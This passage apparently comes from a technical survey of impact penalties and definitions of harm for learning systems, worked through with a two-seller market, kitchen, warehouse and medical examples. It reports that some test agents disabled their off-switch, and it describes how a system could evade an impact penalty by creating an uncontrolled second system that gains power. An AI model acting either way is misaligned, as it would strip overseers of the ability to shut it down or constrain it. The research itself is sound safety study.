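| Method | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
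| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, stepwise inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, penalizing decreases only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

The relative reachability agent failed two tests because it used the inaction baseline and penalized only decreases. Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass every test with AUP's design choices, so the results mostly support those choices rather than the idea of auxiliary goals.

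The stepwise baseline isn't always better, because some offsetting is desirable. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a robot that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise baseline penalizes the robot when it opens the door, but from then on the baseline includes the open door and the coming breakage, so the robot has no reason to close the door. This is why the 2020 paper returns to a baseline that runs from the start.

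Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, consider both baselines unsatisfactory, since one allows all offsetting and the other removes any reason to offset. A system should undo the steps it took to reach its goal, such as opening a door, without undoing the goal itself. They add that doing nothing isn't always safe. If a system is driving a car on a highway, inaction probably means a crash, so almost any action compares well. In environments where small actions have large and unpredictable consequences, the outcome of every action differs greatly from that of inaction, so a penalty strong enough to matter can stop the system from acting at all.

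### Whose abilities count

Turner, the first author of the AUP paper, has also argued that impact happens to agents, not to the world. Rearranging stars that nobody will ever reach would matter to no one, even though the physical change would be enormous. Losing a set of keys can ruin a day despite changing very little physically. A large bonus feels equally important whether or not the recipient knows what matter consists of, which suggests that a sense of impact doesn't depend on a particular description of the world. On this view, a broken vase matters because of what somebody could have done with it.

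In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) relate a similar argument against measuring physical change. If an AI system's actions slightly altered the planets' orbits over a billion years, they would displace so much mass that killing every human would look trivial by comparison.

These arguments suggest a definition of harm that fits learning systems well, in which one system harms another when it lowers the best value the other could reach. But the arguments concern what people find important, and they don't prove that attainable utility is the right quantity to put in a reward function.

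AUP doesn't measure the loss of what others can achieve, because all its attainable utilities belong to the acting system. Naiff and Goel call AUP and relative reachability "indexical" for this reason. Turner uses the system's own ability to achieve goals as a proxy for people's ability to achieve theirs. This is reasonable when a robot breaks a machine that both it and its owner would need. The proxy works less well when the others have different abilities, and it can fail completely when they compete with the system for the same resources, because taking those resources makes the system more able to achieve its goals and the others less able to achieve theirs.

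AUP offers some protection against a system that takes resources, because it penalizes increases in the system's abilities as well as decreases. But Naiff and Goel point out that the system could get around this penalty by creating a second system outside its control and letting that one gain the power, while its own abilities stay about the same.

### Attainable utility in the market

In the two-seller market, seller 2's attainable utility is the highest profit it could make given seller 1's output. Its profit is q2(1 − q1 − q2), which is highest when q2 = (1 − q1)/2. Substituting this gives an attainable utility of

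(1 − q1)²/4.

| Situation | q1 | q2 | Seller 2's profit | Seller 2's attainable utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint-profit point | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.1250 | 0.1406 |
| Nash equilibrium | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.1111 | 0.1111 |
| Both sellers use LOLA | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0800 | 0.0900 |
| Only seller 1 uses LOLA | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

As seller 1 expands from 1/4 to 1/3, seller 2's attainable utility falls from 0.1406 to 0.1111. This loss of 0.0295 is about twice the drop in seller 2's actual profit, and it is larger than the 7/288, or 0.0243, found by adding up the effects of seller 1's learning steps. The earlier sum is smaller because it is based on seller 2's actual output, while the loss in attainable utility is based on seller 2's best output, which is higher until the sellers reach equilibrium.

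The formula contains q1 but not q2, so seller 2's own learning can't affect its attainable utility, and the whole loss comes from seller 1. This separates the two sellers' influence, at least in this market. The measure also works at the equilibrium, where both gradients are zero and the gradient test can't detect any conflict.

The weakness of attainable utility is that it assumes seller 2 will make the best of its situation. In the earlier example where seller 1 tampered with seller 2's reward function, seller 2's real profit fell by 0.053, but its attainable real profit fell by only 0.031, from 0.111 to 0.080. The rest of the loss came from seller 2's own misguided cut in output, which did not reduce the profit it could have earned. Attainable utility therefore misses much of the harm one system can do to another's learning.

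The amount of harm still depends on the baseline. If doing nothing means producing nothing, the harm at the equilibrium is 5/36, as in the earlier table of baselines. If doing nothing means keeping last period's output, the stepwise penalties for seller 1's expansion from the joint-profit point add up to 0.0295.

AUP in its original form would measure no harm here. The random auxiliary rewards in the experiments depended only on the state, and the market has a single state, so no choice of output changes them. Using seller 1's own attainable profit as the auxiliary goal doesn't help either, because that profit is (1 − q2)²/4, which depends only on seller 2's output.

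A penalty on changes in this quantity could even make seller 1 obstruct its rival. At the joint-profit point, seller 1's attainable profit is 0.1406, and it will fall to 0.1111 if seller 2 learns to produce 1/3. With the starting state as the baseline, seller 1 can avoid the penalty by producing 1/2, which keeps seller 2 at 1/4 because that is then seller 2's best output. Seller 1 still earns 1/8, while seller 2's profit drops to 1/16. The penalty on impact thus leads to the same outcome as when a LOLA seller faces a naive one.

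The inaction baseline removes the incentive. Without seller 1, seller 2 would have expanded to 1/2, so holding it at 1/4 moves the market further from the baseline. But applying this baseline requires predicting what seller 2 would have learned on its own.

### Adding other agents' prospects to the reward

A more direct solution is to measure what the others can achieve. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, consider an agent that does its task and leaves, after which others use the same space. The agent doesn't know exactly what the others want, so it has a set of possible value functions V, each with a probability P(V). When it finishes in state s′, it receives its own reward times α1, plus an extra reward times α2. They call the two weights "caring coefficients", and compare three versions of the extra reward:

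- **Expected return** is Σ P(V) · V(s′), the average of what the others can expect.
- **Worst case** is the lowest V(s′) among the value functions that have any probability.
- **Negative change only** is Σ P(V) · min(V(s′), V(s_0)), where s_0 is the starting state. The agent loses reward for making others worse off than they were at the start but gains none for making them better off.

They tested the first version in a simulated kitchen and compared it with two other agents, one with no extra reward and one that considered only its own future use of the kitchen, as in the future-task method. The table shows how many extra steps the acting agent took and how many the next agent needed as a result.

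| Extra reward | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0, next agent fails | 0, next agent fails | 0, next agent fails | 0 and 0 |
| Own future tasks | 1 and 0 | 1, next agent fails | 1 and 1 | 1 and −2 |
| Others' expected return | 1 and 0 | 2 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and −2 |

In the salad scenario, an agent without the extra reward leaves the fridge open and the remaining food spoils. Considering its own future is enough to make it close the door, since the next agent needs the same things it would. In the peanut scenario, the next agent has an allergy. An agent that considers only its own future cleans the kitchen but doesn't disinfect it, so the next agent can't cook. In the salt scenario, it may put the salt on a high shelf, where the next agent, which is shorter, takes longer to reach it. The peanut and salt scenarios show the gap in AUP's approach,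 although the considerate agent had the advantage of knowing the next agent's value function.

Another experiment used a small world in which agents build boxes and share one key to the factory. With α2 at zero, the first agent left with the key, so the second could build nothing. A small positive α2 made the first agent return the key, with little or no loss of reward. At higher settings, the first agent also carried materials to the factory for the second. It lost more reward by doing this than the second agent gained, so their average reward fell.

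The versions also lead to different behaviour when several agents have conflicting interests. In one test, six agents enter by different doors and all want to play with the same doll. With the expected-return version, the first agent leaves the doll near the majority. With the worst-case version, it leaves the doll where the farthest agent's walk is as short as possible. With the negative-change version, it puts the doll back where it was, because any move would hurt one of the six.

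Designers can also set a separate coefficient for each agent. In one test, an agent owns a garden and loses 20 points whenever someone walks through it. An acting agent with a coefficient of 0 for the owner takes the short route through the garden, and one with a coefficient of 1 walks around it. With a coefficient of 10, the acting agent gives up 50 points to put up a fence. The fence protects the owner's prospects but sets back those of a third agent, which has to take a longer route.

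Another version considers what others can do instead of how much reward they will get. In one example, five agents need a key to collect packages, but some can't enter certain rooms. The acting agent leaves the key where two of them can get it when α2 is 1, four when it is 5, and all five when it is 25.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. If the value functions are wrong, the agent may do harm while trying to help. It may also avoid finishing its task, because the penalty for what it leaves behind comes only at the end. Different agents' rewards may also have very different scales, which the coefficients can correct only if someone knows how to set them.

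For learning systems, a more important limit is that the other agents follow fixed policies. The preprint version of *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to agents that act at the same time by adding a share of the others' expected rewards at every step, but the other agents still don't learn.

A considerate system can lose heavily to a learner that is not considerate, even if the learner isn't trying to exploit it. Suppose that seller 1 in the market gives both sellers' profits equal weight, so it aims for a total output of 1/2. If seller 2's output stays fixed at 1/4, seller 1 also produces 1/4. But if seller 2 is a naive learner, it produces more as seller 1 produces less, and seller 1 cuts back further to keep the total at 1/2. Eventually seller 1 produces nothing and seller 2 earns the whole 1/4. If seller 1 instead gives seller 2's profit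 half as much weight as its own, the sellers settle at outputs of 0.2 and 0.4, with profits of 0.08 and 0.16.

### When help counts as harm

AUP penalizes any change in attainable utility, up or down. If the same penalty applied to seller 2's attainable utility in the market, it would be the same whether seller 1 cut its output from 1/3 to 1/4, which helps seller 2, or expanded it from 1/4 to 1/3. Lindner and colleagues note more generally that impact can be negative, neutral or positive, and argue that a measure needs some notion of value to tell these apart.

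A signed measure counts only losses. Relative reachability was signed from the beginning, and the negative-change version in *Be Considerate* is signed too. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) also uses a signed measure. Its agent estimates the value of its actions in imagined situations and receives a penalty only when an action scores worse than doing nothing.

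Turner and colleagues penalized gains as well as losses because a system that is about to be shut down can increase its attainable utility by disabling the off-switch, and a signed penalty wouldn't discourage this. In their tests, the version of AUP that penalized only decreases did disable the switch. Krakovna and colleagues found the same difference in 2018 with the inaction baseline, but noted that penalizing gains can also discourage desirable changes.

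This reason applies only to the system's own abilities. A designer could therefore penalize all changes in what the system itself can achieve, to discourage it from gaining power, but penalize only losses in what others can achieve. The system would then not be penalized for helping others unless doing so also made it more powerful.

Even a signed measure protects other parties' ability to pursue any goal, including goals that nobody should help with. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest using negative weights in these cases, for example when an agent builds a fence to stop a deer from eating vegetables. They warn that someone could also use negative weights to make an agent harm others on purpose.

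### Tests on newer systems

Most experiments on impact measures have used small simulated worlds. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is impractical in larger ones. In the 2020 study, the exact future-task method ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes. A neural-network version could handle the puzzle, but its agent still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent without the extra reward. Later work extended AUP to SafeLife, a more complicated simulated environment, using a single auxiliary reward.

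Recent research has started to measure what happens to others instead of to the acting system. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) trains a network to bring people water while it also earns rewards for a task of its own. The network scores each action by the lowest limit on harm to the recipient that it can still guarantee afterward, and lower limits score higher. Suppose the water is poisoned and a thirsty person can wait only two more steps. Spending one step on its own task hurts no one immediately but leaves too little time to replace the water and serve it, so that action scores 0.2 out of 1. Replacing the water first scores 1.

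Balogh uses a veto instead of subtracting a penalty. If any action scores at least 0.5, the network can choose only among those that do. A large enough reward can outweigh a fixed penalty, but no reward can override the veto. The trained networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes. These guarantees hold only in small worlds that the designer has fully described, and they depend on a correct model of what each action leads to.

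*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP's penalty to language-model agents by replacing its auxiliary values with scores from weaker models. In a text adventure game, this cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of avoidable ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% with about the same game reward. The scores rate each action on qualities such as honesty and fairness, so they don't measure what any other party could still achieve.

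## Harm judged by cause and counterfactual

A fall in what a system earns, or could earn, may have several causes. To attribute the loss to one act, philosophers usually ask what would have happened without that act. Under the counterfactual comparative account, an act harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Feinberg applied this test to the contestant who missed her pageant. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, defines it more exactly: an event is harmful overall for a person if that person is better off in the closest possible world where the event doesn't occur, meaning the one that otherwise differs least from the actual world.

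The philosopher Ben Bradley doubts that this account, or any other, succeeds. In *Doing Away with Harm* (2012), he calls the notion of harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and recommends replacing it with better-behaved notions. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) quote the passage in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* and respond with their own definition. According to Rabenberg's *Harm* (2015), one of Bradley's requirements for a theory of harm is that it fit the data. Bradley thinks two kinds of case prevent this.

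Two cases challenge the counterfactual account of harm. In the first, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him, when Batman seems only to have failed to benefit him. In the second, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball would have killed him. He would have died anyway, so the account implies that the heart attack did him no harm.

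Hanna accepts that Batman harms Robin, though only slightly. The Joker harms Robin by depriving him of a benefit, and does so entirely through Batman's change of mind, so it would be odd to say that the Joker harms Robin but Batman doesn't. Hanna suspects that people resist this conclusion because they are more willing to call an act harmful when they also think it is wrong. On the heart attack, Hanna points out that the account is about overall harm, so it allows an event to be harmful in one respect without being harmful overall.

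The main rival to the counterfactual account defines harming someone as causing them to be in a bad state. *A Simple Analysis of Harm* argues that both accounts are probably false, because each faces counterexamples that seem to refute it. Computer scientists have since developed formal versions of both.

### A formula for counterfactual harm

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) starts from the comparative account and expresses it in a structural causal model, where each variable is a fixed function of its causes and a noise term. The noise term stands for everything the model leaves out. Once the noise values are set, the model gives an outcome for every possible action, including those that nobody took.

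Suppose an action a led to the outcome y. Leaving out background conditions, its harm compared with a default action ā is

h(a, y) = Σ_y* P(Y_ā = y* | a, y) · max(0, U(ā, y*) − U(a, y)).

U is the utility of the affected party, and Y_ā is the outcome the default action would have produced. To apply the formula, one infers the likely noise values from the actual outcome, reruns the model with those values and the default action, and averages the losses. Cases where the default would have been worse count as zero. Benefit has the same formula with the two utilities swapped.

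Richens and colleagues illustrate counterfactual harm with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 has the same survival rate, but it cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. Half of the patients it kills, or 10% of all patients, would have recovered without it, so its expected harm is 0.1. Treatment 1 kills nobody, so its expected harm is 0.

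Expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default. Here the gain is 0.3 for both treatments (0.3 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for treatment 2), so a system that maximizes expected utility ranks them equally. To make it favor the less harmful treatment, Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the harm from the utility. The system then accepts one more unit of expected harm only if expected benefit rises by at least 1 + λ units.

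Penalizing harm differs from avoiding risk. In another example, Alice has invested $80 and can expect a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the stake by up to 20, cancel the investment and return the $80, or make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10. An assistant that penalizes variance never chooses the guaranteed $10, however large the penalty. It rescales the investment or, once the penalty is large enough, cancels it, because it treats the market's ups and downs as if it had caused them. An assistant that penalizes harm takes the $10 if λ is above about 12, and otherwise multiplies the stake by 20.

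### Why outcomes are not enough

Alice could fix the first assistant by adding a bonus for the clever trade, but Richens and colleagues prove that no such fix works in every environment. They call an objective factual if it scores only the circumstances, the action and the outcome, as ordinary rewards do. An action is strictly harmful if some alternative has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. Given a default and two other actions whose possible utilities overlap, every factual objective favours or permits a strictly harmful action in some environment, even if the system retrains there.

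The two treatments illustrate the proof. In one world, the patients who die under treatment 2 would all have recovered untreated, while those who die under treatment 1 would have died anyway. In another world, the treatments' roles are swapped. In both worlds, 50% of patients survive without treatment and 80% survive with either treatment, so every clinical trial gives the same results. A factual objective must therefore rank the treatments the same way in both worlds, and in at least one of them it will rank the more harmful treatment first or rank the two equally.

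The theorem proves only that such environments exist, not that they are common. Even a system that reasons about counterfactuals, the proposed remedy, cannot use those trials to tell the two worlds apart, so it needs a causal model from another source. Richens and colleagues assume that this model is available, but acknowledge that this is unlikely in complex settings.

The worked case is the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole. Its model comes from a meta-analysis of randomized trials and predicts how much a daily dose improves a patient's symptoms. The average improvement is greatest at 19.3 mg a day. With no drug as the default and λ = 100, the best dose drops to 17.3 mg. Near the most effective dose, harm rises steeply for little added benefit, so a lower dose can cut expected harm by 90% while reducing the average effect by 2%.

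The 90% is a share of a very small expected harm. With the published parameters, expected harm at 19.3 mg is about 0.005 points on the symptom scale, compared with an average improvement of about 10.4, which is why λ has to be so large to change the dose. Harm here means only worse symptoms than without the drug, because the utility function doesn't include side effects.

### Actual causes and a default utility

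Beckers and colleagues think that comparing an act with its absence is too crude a test of causation, and that harm inherits the problem. They use a definition of actual causation developed by Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and make it contrastive. Doing x rather than x′ caused the outcome o rather than o′ if

- x and o both happened,
- switching from x to x′ would have produced o′, possibly while holding some other variables at the values they actually had, and
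- x contains no irrelevant parts.

The heart attack counts as the cause of Batman's death because we may hold other variables fixed. The cannonball did not kill Batman, since he was already dead. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives.

An act then harms someone if it caused an outcome that is worse for them than the contrasting one and also falls below a default utility, which is what the person could reasonably expect. The default is part of the model, and Beckers and colleagues give no general recipe for choosing it. In their example, a diner leaves no tip. This harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters can count on tips, but harms nobody in much of Europe.

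Beckers and colleagues also define strict harm, which further requires that the alternative, with nothing held fixed, would have left the person no worse off than they are. In their example, a self-driving car steers into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car, injuring its passenger, Bob. By their definition the car harmed Bob, because hitting the fence injured him, but it did not strictly harm him, because doing nothing would have injured him much more severely. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would have steered around the obstacle. The harm is strict if the model includes that third option and Bob is right about his driving, but the definition doesn't settle either question.

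### Overload, quotas and obstacles

Neither group of researchers used examples with systems that learn together, but their hard cases are easy to adapt to such systems. Suppose systems 1 and 2 each send 120 requests to a server that can handle 100. The server fails, and system 3, which depends on it, loses its reward. This is overdetermination, because either system's requests would have been enough to cause the failure. If system 1 had sent nothing, the server would still have failed, so system 1 did no harm by the counterfactual account. The same is true of system 2, although together they caused the whole loss.

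With 60 requests each, removing either system would have saved the server, so each one counts as causing the full loss. A system could therefore reduce its measured harm to zero by sending more requests, provided the other did too. Much of the puzzle comes from the server's sharp threshold. If the server slowed gradually as the load grew, removing either system would help.

Beckers and colleagues' definition handles this case better. Neither system's act alone is a cause, because the server stays down as long as the other system is held at 120. The two acts together are a cause with no irrelevant part, so the pair harmed system 3, and each act is part of the cause. The definition doesn't divide the loss between them, but the Shapley value, which averages over the order of arrival, would assign half to each. Richens and colleagues' formula can also find the harm, but only if someone decides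 to treat the pair as a single agent.

The heart-attack case is an example of pre-emption. The same problem arises if system 1 uses up the last of a data quota that system 3 needs, when system 2 would have used it a moment later. System 3 would have had no quota either way, so the basic formula gives zero harm. Richens and colleagues instead use a path-specific version of the formula, which follows an action's effects along some causal routes and blocks others. Blocking the route from system 1 to system 2 keeps system 2 idle, as it actually was, so system 1 is assigned the full harm. Beckers and colleagues reach the same conclusion by holding system 2's inaction fixed.

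They object that Richens and colleagues never say how to choose the paths, which lets a modeller adjust the answer. Richens and colleagues reply that the right choice depends on the question, and offer two stories with identical causal models. In one, a thief takes $1 from Bob, which prevents another thief from taking $2. In the other, someone shoots Bob painlessly to save him from being tortured to death. Most people would say the thief harmed Bob, and many would say the shooter did not. A formula that uses only the causal model and the utilities cannot give both answers.

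The choice of paths also matters in the two-seller market. At the Nash equilibrium, seller 1's presence lowers seller 2's profit by 1/9 along the direct path, with seller 2's output held at 1/3, and by 5/36 if the calculation also includes seller 2's response. These losses correspond to two of the baselines compared earlier. Both definitions also require causal models without loops, so a model of two learners that keep reacting to each other needs separate variables for every round.

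As an example of omission, suppose a warehouse robot drives past a crate that is blocking another robot's route. If the default action is to drive past, Richens and colleagues' formula gives zero harm, because the robot's action is the same as the default. If the robot's job includes clearing the aisles, the default is to move the crate, and leaving it there is harmful. Beckers and colleagues make the same distinction through the default utility, which depends on whether the second robot could expect a clear route.

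The approaches differ when a third robot has dropped the crate there. To count dropping it as harm, Beckers and colleagues need a default utility equal to that of a clear route. But the passing robot also caused the route to be blocked rather than clear, so under this default it harmed the second robot too, even if clearing aisles was never its job. Richens and colleagues raise this objection with a version of the golf-clubs story. They avoid the problem by giving each action its own default, which is not dropping crates for the third robot and driving past for the passing robot.

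| Case | Richens and colleagues, all paths | Richens and colleagues, direct path | Beckers and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System 1 and another send 120 requests each | no harm | no harm | harm by the pair |
| System 1 and another send 60 requests each | full harm | full harm | harm |
| System 1 uses a quota that another would have used | no harm | full harm | harm |
| Robot leaves a crate, clearing is not its job | no harm | no harm | no harm, unless the default is a clear route |
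| Robot leaves a crate, clearing is its job | full harm | full harm | harm |

Using a default action to judge harm also has a weakness. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who prescribes the standard drug to a patient, who then has a rare and severe allergic reaction. If the default is to follow the guidelines, the doctor counts as having done no harm. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a point of comparison and does not define what is right, and that comparing with no treatment gives the expected result, that the doctor harmed the patient.

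Beckers and colleagues have a separate account of the amount of harm. As Richens and colleagues describe it, this account compares an act with the best alternative in each individual case. By that standard even treatment 1 is harmful, because 16% of patients die under it but would have survived under treatment 2. Checking for actual causes is also slow in large models, since nobody knows an efficient general method. Beckers and colleagues expect real disputes to involve only a few variables, which may be true of a car crash but is less plausible when harm arises over thousands of learning steps.

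### What an average can hide

Most evidence about learning systems consists of averages. Suppose a change in system 1 raises system 2's success rate from 50% to 60%. The change could still have caused harm, because all the following are consistent with those figures.

| Out of 100 cases | Least harm | Outcomes independent | Most harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success with or without the change | 50 | 30 | 10 |
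| Failure turned into success | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Success turned into failure | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Failure with or without the change | 40 | 20 | 0 |

In every column, 50 cases succeed without the change and 60 with it. Write p0 and p1 for the two success rates. A harmed case must succeed without the change and fail with it, so the harm rate can't exceed the share of cases that do either. It also can't be less than any fall in the average:

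max(0, p0 − p1) ≤ harm rate ≤ min(p0, 1 − p1).

With 0.5 and 0.6, the range is 0 to 0.4. More data of the same kind won't narrow it, because no case runs both with and without the change.

Splitting the cases into groups can narrow the possible range of the harm rate, which is the share of cases that go from success to failure. Suppose half the tasks are easy, and the change lowers success on them from 80% to 60% and raises success on the hard half from 20% to 60%. The overall averages are still 50% and 60%, but the harm rate must be between 20% and 40% on the easy tasks and between 0% and 20% on the hard ones, so it is between 10% and 30% overall.

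When the causal model is unknown, Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper bound on harm in place of the true harm. This keeps a system at least as averse to harm as its designer intended, but the bound is often too loose to guide a choice. The bound is min(0.5, 0.2) = 0.2 for both of their treatments, so it can't distinguish the treatment that harms nobody from the one that kills patients who would otherwise have lived.

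Harm in a single case is easier to measure in software than in patients, because engineers can often save the state of every system and run the same episode with and without the change, using the same random numbers both times. Comparing the two runs measures the harm directly. This works well in a simulator, but it is less reliable once the runs diverge and start to use their random numbers for different decisions. Engineers can't replay the past for systems already trading in a real market.

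Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build harm rates into training. In their introductory example, four patients each receive surgery or medication at two points in time. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but in half of the eight decisions the patient does worse than they would have with medication. Surgery followed by medication gives a total of 29 and cuts the harm rate to a quarter.

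Their method subtracts β times the estimated harm rate from each recorded outcome, and then trains a policy on the adjusted data. To get a single estimate instead of a range, they assume a form for the relationship between a patient's outcomes under the two actions. If that relationship is Gaussian, the harm rate is

Φ((r′ − r)/σ), with σ² = s² + s′² − 2ρ·s·s′,

where r and s are the mean and standard deviation of the outcome under the chosen action, r′ and s′ are those under the reference action, Φ is the normal cumulative distribution, and ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes.

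ρ can't be estimated from any data, but it strongly affects the harm rate. If an action raises the mean outcome by half a standard deviation and leaves the spread unchanged, the harm rate is 13% when ρ is 0.9 but 36% when ρ is 0. Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values for ρ. In their simulations, the method reduced harm while keeping outcomes fairly high, and they also applied it to data from HIV treatment.

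Some of their assumptions fit medicine better than markets. They treat individuals as independent of one another and assume that an action's average effects stay the same, which fails when other systems are learning. Their harm rate also compares only the immediate outcomes of two actions in the same state. If a pricing system earned its rival a little more today but led the rival into a worse position tomorrow, that would not count as harm at that step.

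Another way to anticipate harm is to study the system that might cause it. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer can infer from watching an AI system's decisions and their results. They assume that the system maximizes a known utility according to some internal causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of the system's decisions in the training environment.

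They prove that even then, behaviour alone can't reveal how much harm the system's model predicts from its decisions. Many internal models fit the same behaviour but can imply different things about what would have happened otherwise, so an observer can only calculate bounds on the predicted harm. The result applies to predicted harm, which may differ from the harm the system causes.

The same gap affects predictions of what the system will do in new conditions. In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and doctors then want to use it for patients whose blood pressure is held fixed by a second drug. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that match everything observed so far. For the new patients, one predicts success rates of 20% and 80% for the two treatments, and the other predicts 80% and 40%, so the AI could prefer either treatment. An observer can sometimes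 rule out a dangerous decision in advance, and this is easier when the new conditions were common in training.

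## Where the definitions agree and where they differ

Most of the definitions agree about one small learning step when nothing else changes. They differ when other systems change at the same time, when learning has stopped, or when the baseline changes. The two-seller market is simple enough to show where each difference begins.

### The conditions for agreement

Suppose system i takes one gradient step of size δ while system j keeps its policy fixed. Write g_i for system i's own gradient and g_j for its cross-gradient. The step changes system j's value by

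ΔV_j = δ · ⟨g_i, g_j⟩ + terms in δ² and higher.

The gradient test uses the sign of the first term. The per-victim test uses the sign of ΔV_j, if the baseline is the moment before the step. The counterfactual test compares V_j after the step with what it would have been had system i skipped the step. Since nothing else has changed, V_j would have stayed the same without the step, so the per-victim and counterfactual tests both measure ΔV_j. The gradient test gives the same sign if the first term isn't zero and the step is small enough for that term to dominate.

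How small the step must be depends on how sharply V_j curves. A function is L-smooth if its gradient changes by at most L for each unit of distance. Kim and Sycara prove a lemma about steps that raise an L-smooth function. Applied to −V_j, the same reasoning gives a limit for losses:

ΔV_j ≤ δ · ⟨g_i, g_j⟩ + (L/2) · δ² · ‖g_i‖².

If the gradients conflict, the first term on the right is negative, and the whole right-hand side is negative when

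δ < 2|⟨g_i, g_j⟩| / (L‖g_i‖²).

A conflict therefore guarantees a loss for any step below this size. In the market, V_2 has no curvature in q1, so a conflict guarantees a loss at any step size.

The limit matters when V_j curves. Suppose a warehouse robot earns 1 for every metre it pushes a crate, and pushing the crate x metres changes a second robot's value by −x + 2x², because a short push blocks the second robot's route but a long one clears it. At the start, the first robot's own gradient is 1, its cross-gradient is −1 and L is 4, so the limit is 0.5. A step of 0.4 lowers the second robot's value by 0.08, but a step of 0.6 raises it by 0.12, even though the starting gradients conflict equally in both cases.

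If system j is already playing its best response to system i, a small change in θ_i has the same first-order effect on system j's attainable utility as on its actual value. In general, a change in θ_i can affect the best value system j could reach by changing what its best policy earns or by changing which policy is best. At a best response, system j's own gradient is zero, so a small adjustment to its policy gains nothing to first order, and only the change in what its current policy earns remains. This is the envelope theorem from economics.

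In the market, seller 2's attainable profit is (1 − q1)²/4, which changes at a rate of −(1 − q1)/2 as q1 rises. Its actual profit changes at a rate of −q2. The two rates are equal exactly when seller 2 produces its best output, (1 − q1)/2. At the Nash equilibrium, both rates are −1/3. At the joint-profit point, where seller 2 produces less than its best output, the rate is −0.375 for attainable profit and −0.25 for actual profit.

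A step from outputs of 0.2 and 0.4 meets all the conditions. Seller 2 is at its best output, and seller 1's own gradient is 0.2, so a step size of 0.1 adds 0.02 to seller 1's output. Seller 2 loses 0.008 by the gradient, per-victim and counterfactual tests, and its attainable profit falls by 0.0079.

This agreement concerns average values. Richens and colleagues count losses case by case, so their formula can give some expected harm even when V_j rises, as with the treatment that saved many patients and killed a few. Only harm minus benefit has to have the same sign as the results of the other tests.

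### When one of the conditions fails

At the Nash equilibrium, seller 1's own gradient is zero, so it has stopped learning and there is no step to test. Neither seller's profit is changing. Yet seller 2 earns 1/9, when it could earn 1/4 if it were alone in the market. The counterfactual test and attainable utility both count the difference, 5/36, as harm if the alternative is a market without seller 1.

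Balduzzi and colleagues describe a game in which even the cross-gradients are zero at the equilibrium. System 1 controls w1 and earns w1·w2 − (ε/2)·w1², and system 2 controls w2 and earns w1·w2 − (ε/2)·w2², where ε is small. At (0, 0) both earn nothing. A system that moves alone lowers its own value slightly and leaves the other's unchanged. If both moved to (1, 1), each would earn 1 − ε/2, but we can see this missed gain only by considering a joint move. Probably neither system is harming the other here, since each only fails to provide a benefit that would require the other's help.

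A second condition fails when seller 2 is far from its best response. Suppose its factory is closed for repairs, so it produces nothing and its policy is frozen. Seller 1 takes a step that raises its output from 0.25 to 0.3. Seller 2's profit is zero before and after the step, and would have been zero without it, so there is no harm under the gradient, per-victim and counterfactual tests. But the profit seller 2 would earn at its best response falls from 0.1406 to 0.1225.

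How much this matters depends on whether the factory reopens. If it does, and seller 2 starts learning with a step size of 0.1, its first step will earn it 0.0441 instead of 0.0506, so seller 1's expansion will also have damaged seller 2's learning. If the factory never reopens, seller 2 has lost an opportunity it would not have used.

Actual and attainable value can move in opposite directions. Suppose a warehouse system closes one corridor and opens a shorter one. A delivery robot that follows its old policy now takes 12 minutes instead of 10, so its actual value has fallen. Its attainable value has risen, because it could now take 8. Attainable value is the better guide if the robot is likely to find the new corridor soon.

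A third condition fails when both systems move. At the joint-profit point, a small increase in seller 1's output lowers seller 2's profit at a rate of 0.25, and an equal increase in seller 2's own output raises it at the same rate. The first-order effects cancel. If both sellers add Δ, however, each one's profit is

1/8 − 2Δ²,

so both lose. With a step size of 0.1, Δ is 0.025, which gives the loss of 0.00125 found earlier.

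The per-victim test gives this net loss. The counterfactual test for seller 1 compares seller 2's actual earnings with what it would have earned if seller 1 had skipped its step and seller 2 had still taken its own. Seller 2 would have earned 0.1306 instead of 0.1238, so seller 1 did 0.0069 of harm. This is more than five times the net loss, because seller 2's own step made up for most of the damage.

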